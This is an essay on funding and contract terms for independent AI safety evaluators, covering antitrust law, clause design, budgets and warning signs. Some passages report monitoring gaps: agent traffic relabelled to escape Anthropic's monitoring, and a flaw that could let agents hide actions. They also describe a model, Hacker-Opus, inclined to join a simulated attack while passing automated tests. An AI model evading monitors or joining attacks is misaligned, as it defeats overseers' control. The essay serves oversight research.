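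Rivalry between developers gave Goodfire a commercial reason to stay independent. If OpenAI had bought it, competitors would have had reason to hesitate before letting its software examine their models. Goodfire still has a tie to one of those competitors, Anthropic, which invested $1 million in it in 2025. That sum is tiny next to $5 billion, but it means that a company working inside OpenAI is partly owned by OpenAI's closest rival.

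Other testing companies have already been acquired. *Staying the Course* (aicentral, 2026) reported that OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes a tool for testing AI applications, in April 2026. Anthropic has begun talks about evaluation work with several organisations, including Hugging Face, according to Clubic, even though the chipmaker Nvidia has bought Hugging Face. Nvidia sells chips to many developers, so it would have a stake in the success of the companies Hugging Face evaluated.

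METR is a non-profit, so it has no shareholders who could sell it to a developer, whereas OpenAI could have bought Goodfire. An evaluator with investors could promise each customer that it will return the customer's data and stop work if a competing developer takes control of the evaluator. Developers could also promise not to recruit an evaluator's team during an assessment. Each should make that promise separately, in its own contract, because the US Justice Department treats some agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff as crimes.

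### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans those that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition.

Paying into the same independent fund is unlikely to break the law by itself. The danger comes from what the donors agree alongside it:

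| Joint decision | Possible antitrust problem | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| How much each company spends on outside testing | The companies might agree to keep spending down | Each company sets its own contribution |
| What to pay evaluators | The buyers would be fixing the price of evaluators' work | The fund's managers set the fees |
| Which publication terms evaluators must accept | Refusing everyone who objects could be a boycott | Each company negotiates separately |
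| A shared safety standard | It could shut out smaller rivals | An outside body writes it and invites smaller companies to take part |
| When to release models | The companies would be limiting output | Each company decides alone after seeing its own results |

An agreement that harms competition may be illegal even if its motive is good. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which asked antitrust experts about AI safety agreements, cited the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the court rejected that defence. Developers that agreed on a standard fee for evaluators could not count on a similar argument that the fee protected the quality of evaluations.

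Legal uncertainty can also stop harmless cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and pooled resources even when they would clearly help. Companies' lawyers often cannot quickly approve a researcher's request to contact a counterpart elsewhere, and Just Security suggests that the burden may be greater for startups, which can afford less legal advice. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only released models, and reports a suggestion that antitrust concerns may limit work on unreleased ones. Trade secrets would explain that limit at least as well.

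Developers have also cooperated when they had a strong reason to. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to catch Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). That September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers' reluctance to pay may be a bigger obstacle to shared funding for evaluators than antitrust law.

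American companies have had little guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines, including the "safety zones" for projects that carried little legal risk. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for views on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Another submission, aicentral reports, proposed a combined market share threshold of 25% for joint research. This would do little for frontier companies, since if five developers shared a market equally, any two would together hold 40%.

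Officials have been wary of going further. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which quotes both men, suggests that a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity could serve as a model. That statement reassured companies that they could share technical details of threats, as opposed to prices or business plans. A similar statement for AI would help developers that tell a shared evaluator about a dangerous flaw, but not those that want to agree on release dates.

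In the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks (2026) propose an antitrust exemption for organisations that exchange information or "assistance" to reduce serious AI security risks. Assistance includes software, hardware, data, personnel and "other resources". Two developers that jointly lent METR engineers and computers to test for biological weapons risks would probably qualify, and a joint gift of money might. The developers would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose accounted for only an insubstantial part of the project. The exemption would not cover boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information, so developers still could not compare what they pay evaluators.

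More controversially, the bill would also allow companies to agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. Latta proposed similar language in the House in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, and Gold (2026) reported on the Senate effort in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that by early November the House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own.

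Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but wanted clearer guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Guidance would probably be enough for joint support of evaluators. The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a planned project. A pooled fund could request one letter covering all its donors, so small recipients would not each need an antitrust lawyer.

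Such a letter would not stop private lawsuits. A case filed in 2026 already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow AI progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, can limit the damages participants pay if they notify the government, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes its protection as only partial. A fund that pays for tests and lets each developer decide how to act on the results would be much easier to defend than an agreement to slow down.

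### How rivalry can help

Competition can also push developers to offer evaluators more. Altman matched Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators the same day. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, notes that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also endorsed versions of Amodei's wider proposal within hours. No fund or law required this, and negotiating jointly would probably have taken the companies months.

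The free-riding example leaves out the reputation a company may gain by hosting respected evaluators. The company may look safer than its rivals to customers and to the researchers it hopes to hire, and it doesn't have to share that advantage. Funding a shared test brings a company much less credit, because every developer can use the test. Rivalry is therefore more likely to lead developers to improve evaluators' access than to fund tools that the whole field needs.

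Rivalry between developers is also more effective at getting companies to make promises than at getting them to keep them. thezvi points out that OpenAI presented its narrower November scheme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI was also under pressure over the Hugging Face attack, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason it acted.

Evaluators can still use the competition between developers to get better terms. If they publish the terms that each developer offers, a journalist or customer can ask why one company allows less than another, and an evaluator can cite the better offer in its next negotiation. This works only while developers negotiate separately. If developers agreed on common terms for all evaluators, the most generous company would have less reason to offer more, and the common terms might be close to what the least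 generous company would accept.

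## Writing the agreement and noticing when it fails

An evaluator that gets a better offer by citing a rival developer's terms still needs to put that offer in a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that developers usually write a separate contract for each evaluator, with terms that outsiders rarely see. Charnock and colleagues suggest contract templates to reduce the drafting work. The two sides would normally start by defining the purpose of the evaluator's work, because funding, access and publication rights all depend on it.

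### Purpose and scope

A clause that only commits both sides to collaborate on AI safety leaves the job unclear and lets the developer rule out any awkward subject later. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between checking a developer's own evaluations, testing its claims by other methods, and adding expertise or staff to the developer's internal team. It accepts that the last of these is less about evaluating claims, so a body hired to do it should not call its work an independent evaluation.

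A stronger clause names the questions, systems and model versions, lists what it excludes, and reserves perhaps a fifth of the time for unexpected leads. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions the evaluator examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that findings should lapse automatically once a key assumption stops being true. Under these terms, a developer cannot use a favourable report on one model to promote the next. The small body gives up a broad, quotable conclusion and must track when its findings expire.

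### Money and notice

Under a weak clause, the developer pays for one year at a time, only after accepting the report, and any unused credits expire in December. Each term gives the developer a chance to show its displeasure. A stronger clause fixes payments for three years, requires them in advance, sets the date of the renewal decision before any report is due, and keeps credits valid until the study ends. The developer then risks paying for work that has become outdated, which can happen quickly in AI. The small body cannot ask for more when salaries rise unless the clause adjusts the payments.

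A right for either side to leave on 30 days' notice favours the developer, which would lose only an evaluator, while the evaluator might lose its staff. A stronger clause requires the developer to give a year's notice and keep paying throughout. It also rules out an unfavourable finding as a reason to end the agreement early.

The developer needs an exception for serious breaches, such as a leak of its models' weights. Someone outside both organisations should decide whether a breach occurred. The developer could suspend access at once but would have to keep paying until that person ruled, so it might spend months paying a body it no longer trusts. Because the developer cannot easily leave, it will probably make the small body a lower initial offer.

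### Access and refusals

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to give assessors only the minimum information necessary, but it is hard to know what is necessary before an assessment begins. When METR's researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and let the agent avoid monitoring entirely. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR considered some of the weaknesses "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator limited to a list of documents chosen beforehand could easily have missed them.

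Under a weak clause, the developer grants whatever access it considers appropriate. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer instead grant every relevant request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator. The small body can log each request with the date, the developer's answer and reason, and any conclusion that a refusal weakened. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

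Broad access takes up engineers' time and makes security harder to plan. Charnock and colleagues add that once a developer has shared internal documents, a court may be able to force their disclosure. The small body has to accept vetting, company laptops and activity logs, which can show the developer what the body is investigating. It could ask for a neutral third party to hold its notes so that the developer cannot read or delete them.

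### Editorial control and redactions

OpenAI's published contract excerpts set no deadline for the written approval that assessors need before they publish. A stronger clause gives the developer 20 working days to correct errors and request redactions from a fixed list of categories. After that, the small body can publish even if the developer has not replied. The small body states whether each redaction affects a conclusion, and any redaction that hides a flaw ends once the developer fixes the flaw.

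The developer loses control over timing, so a critical report may appear in the week of a product launch. The small body needs a lawyer to help decide what is confidential, and it could face a legal claim if it gets this wrong.

Charnock and colleagues describe an "exit clause" as a compromise for developers that would otherwise refuse to take part. The developer can block publication of the findings, but the public still learns the review's purpose and dates. This is better than silence, because readers can ask why a review produced no report. The clause is acceptable for a first pilot but not for a lasting arrangement, since the developer could use it whenever the results were bad.

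A short public summary can also mislead. Charnock and colleagues warn of possible pressure to omit a near miss because it caused no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness. The small body should therefore have the final say over what the summary includes.

### Conflicts, cooling-off periods and rotation

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, through a deliberately absurd story about a family. A brother and sister found an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his sister his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity helps to fund. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with enough equity to replace the shares he gave up.

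Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. A contract can do more about pending job offers than about an evaluator's wish for repeat work.

Under a weak clause, staff declare their current investments once, at the start. A stronger clause also covers jobs and consulting over the previous two years. It requires anyone who receives a job offer from the developer to report it within a week, and to leave the project if they want to pursue the offer.

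*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction. The developer could agree to wait a year after a report before hiring anyone who led the evaluation. The small body could agree that new staff from the developer will not evaluate that developer's models in their first year. The developer would lose recruits who know its weak points, and the small body might have to pay more to attract people. California law voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so a body there may have to rely on disclosure and moving staff between projects.

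The agreement needs to set a numerical limit for rotation, because a promise to rotate staff "where practical" is too vague to enforce. The lead evaluator could step down after three consecutive reports on the same developer and spend a month handing over to a successor chosen without the developer's involvement. The developer would have to vet the successor and explain its systems again. The small body would need a second person capable of leading the work, which may be the hardest requirement for an organisation with a dozen staff.

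### Legal protection for testing

If a contract omits legal protection, an evaluator may worry that a test will break the developer's ordinary terms of use. In a stronger contract, the developer promises not to sue evaluators or suspend their accounts over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. The contract defines which activities are protected and when the protection ends. It also preserves evaluators' whistleblower rights and sets out what happens if a court demands their records.

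The developer's employees need protection too, especially because OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked with outside investigators. The contract could list what employees may share and bar the developer from punishing anyone who stays within the list.

The developer takes on the risk of a clumsy test, which might set off false alarms in a live monitoring system. The small body has to stay within the scope, or get permission before following a promising lead beyond it. It may also need insurance, because the developer's promise does not bind anyone else. If an AI agent escaped during a test and damaged another company's systems, that company could still sue.

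### Escalating serious findings

Under a weak clause, the evaluator tells its usual contact about a problem and hopes the developer will fix it. This can work. After METR found a bug that had left some activity by Anthropic's agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, although METR's public report describes no formal escalation process. A formal process matters more when the developer disagrees or a fix would be expensive.

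Charnock and colleagues propose that a named senior employee responsible for safety should receive the findings and answer for the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. A contract could give that employee five working days to respond to a serious finding before the evaluator could go to the board.

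The evaluator also needs the right to return and retest. CNA reported that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes. One of the weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system.

Escalating to a government exposes the developer to legal action, so some developers may refuse a clause that allows it. The small body would need someone on call to follow up, and it might not be invited back after using the clause. Publishing the developer's response is easier to agree on. When OpenAI had outsiders review its safety testing of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released, it recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected others, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*.

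### Publishing the terms

The excerpts from OpenAI's contracts define the agreement's terms as confidential. An evaluator bound by such a clause might be unable to tell readers that the developer had approved its report. A stronger clause lets either side publish the whole contract, except for personal details and security arrangements, before work starts, and publish any later changes.

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI "meta-transparency", and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce published the conditions for its staff before its own pilot began. These examples should make it harder for a developer to insist on secrecy. But publication has drawbacks for both sides, because the next evaluator can ask the developer for the same terms and the next developer can see how little the small body accepted.

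### An invented budget

A hypothetical small body spends $6 million a year. Developer A supplies half of this, with $1.5 million in cash and $1.5 million in credits for its own models. Foundations and governments provide the other $3 million.

The $4.5 million in cash pays for 12 staff at $300,000 each and $900,000 of other costs, including rent, legal help and the use of rivals' models. The body spends $900,000 of the credits on testing A's models. It uses the remaining $600,000 to have A's best model grade the answers of models from developers B and C.

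The body publishes a critical report, and A leaves on 30 days' notice. With $3 million in cash and its other costs unchanged, the body can pay only seven staff. The tests of A's models stop, and so do the tests of its rivals B's and C's models, because the body can no longer afford to grade them. If it bought the $600,000 of grading at full price, it could pay only five staff. It could use another model for the grading, but would then have to regrade old answers to keep its results comparable.

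Suppose instead that the body caps each developer's support at 20% of the body's income, or $1.2 million, counting cash and credits together. A gives $900,000 in credits and $300,000 in cash. B gives $1.2 million in cash, C gives $600,000, and the other donors still give $3 million. The body uses A's credits only to test A's models and pays cash for all grading. Each developer must give a year's notice, and the body has a reserve of $1.8 million.

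If the notice period is $N$ months, the reserve is $R$ and the lost income is $L$ a year, the body can continue all its work for

$$N + \frac{12R}{L}\ \text{months}$$

| Who leaves | Income lost per year | Paid notice | Reserve lasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, under the original terms | $3 million | 1 month | No reserve | 1 month |
| A, under the new terms | $1.2 million | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
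| A, B and C together | $3 million | 12 months | About 7 months | About 19 months |
| Five developers, each at the cap | $6 million | 12 months | Under 4 months | Under 16 months |

The new terms give the body two and a half years to replace A. But developers still provide half of its income, so if all three leave, it loses as much as it did when A left under the original terms. With five developers at the cap, the body would depend on them entirely without breaking its own rule. Developers might all leave because of a recession, or because one report exposed a fault in all their models.

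A second cap, on funding from all developers combined, would help. If it were set at 30%, or $1.8 million, the reserve would last a year after the notice period, giving the body 24 months in total. But the body would have to raise $4.2 million from other donors instead of $3 million.

The reserve would also take six years to build if the body saved 5% of its income each year, so it should ask its donors for one at the start. A developer might also stop paying during the notice period, knowing that an organisation with 12 staff can hardly afford to sue. Developer A could prevent this by placing $1.2 million with a neutral holder when it signs. Even then, it could end access to its unreleased models on the first day of the notice period.

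### Warning signs

An outsider can see some signs of trouble without reading the contract. Each has an innocent explanation, so it should prompt a check rather than an accusation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The scope shrinks | The parties are starting with a small pilot | Compare the evaluator's proposal with the final scope, and see whether the missing subjects return in the next phase |
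| Reports come out late | The developer needed time to fix a dangerous flaw | Compare the dates of the draft, the developer's comments and the fix |
| Redactions have no explanation | Even an explanation would help an attacker | Have an independent expert read the full text, and ask for an explanation after the fix |
| No report is unfavourable | The developer's safeguards are good, or it fixed faults before publication | Give the evaluator a system with a known fault, and count the problems it reported privately |
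| Renewals soon follow favourable reports | Contracts end when projects do | See whether the first contract set the renewal date, and look at what followed critical reports |
| Staff move to the funder | Few other employers need their skills | Compare the dates of job talks and reports, and see whether authors of critical reports get offers too |

A shrinking scope can be hard to interpret, as OpenAI's November scheme shows. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but OpenAI agreed to a study of one training run. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That answer will look sound if METR's next assignment includes incidents, but if OpenAI keeps leaving them out, it should explain why.

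To check an evaluator that never finds anything wrong, a checker can plant a fault and see whether the evaluator finds it. This resembles the colleges' repeat readings in Gujarat, except that the checker knows the right answer beforehand. Missing a planted fault does not prove bias, because the test may be weak. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's own automated tests failed to detect severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, even though it was strongly inclined to join in a simulated Hugging Face attack. A second evaluator should therefore try to find the same fault. If others find it easily, bias becomes a more likely explanation for the first evaluator's miss.

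Patterns in renewals are easy to overinterpret. Suppose a developer renews half its contracts for reasons unrelated to the findings, and an evaluator has written two critical reports. There is a one in four chance that neither was followed by a renewal. With five critical reports, the chance that none was falls to about 3%. Few evaluators have written that many about one developer, so pooling the records of several evaluators would help, but their contracts would have to let them publish their renewal dates.

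### When to refuse or leave

A small body should refuse support if the payment depends on the result, or if the developer can block a report and also forbid the body from saying so. It should also refuse if the terms are secret, because readers cannot allow for restrictions they don't know about, or if it would become so dependent on the money that it would have to close within a few months of the developer leaving.

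Some weaker terms are tolerable for a short time. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, but the public knows this and can judge its work with that in mind. A newcomer might reasonably accept the same condition for one pilot with a fixed end date. If the developer offered the same terms for a second project, the newcomer should ask what it would have to do to get better ones.

Once work has started, the body should take a single disputed redaction to the developer's board through the agreed route rather than leave over it. It should leave if the developer removes a finding because it is unfavourable, punishes employees for answering questions within the rules, or ignores a serious danger after the board has heard about it. It should also leave if the developer keeps misquoting the body's conclusions, since staying would lend support to the false version.

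A safety body's withdrawal can suit a developer that wants less scrutiny. The body could therefore withdraw in stages, first publicly suspending its involvement and giving the developer a month to fix the problem. It could use its reserve funds to keep testing the released models. If the problem puts people at immediate risk, the safety body should privately tell a government agency without waiting for the month to end.

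The body should publish a statement within 30 days of leaving. The statement should give the dates and purpose of the work, the money and credits received, and any sum returned. It should list the requests the developer refused, the questions still unanswered, and whether earlier reports still hold. It should also explain why the body left, as far as confidentiality allows, and disclose whether the developer saw the text before publication.

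The original contract has to include the right to publish this statement and keep that right in force after the contract ends, because a developer is unlikely to grant it during a dispute. The contract should also set an end date for the duty of confidentiality. In one of the excerpts OpenAI published, that duty ends two years after the company shares the information, except for trade secrets. An evaluator that left under those terms could publish a fuller account later.
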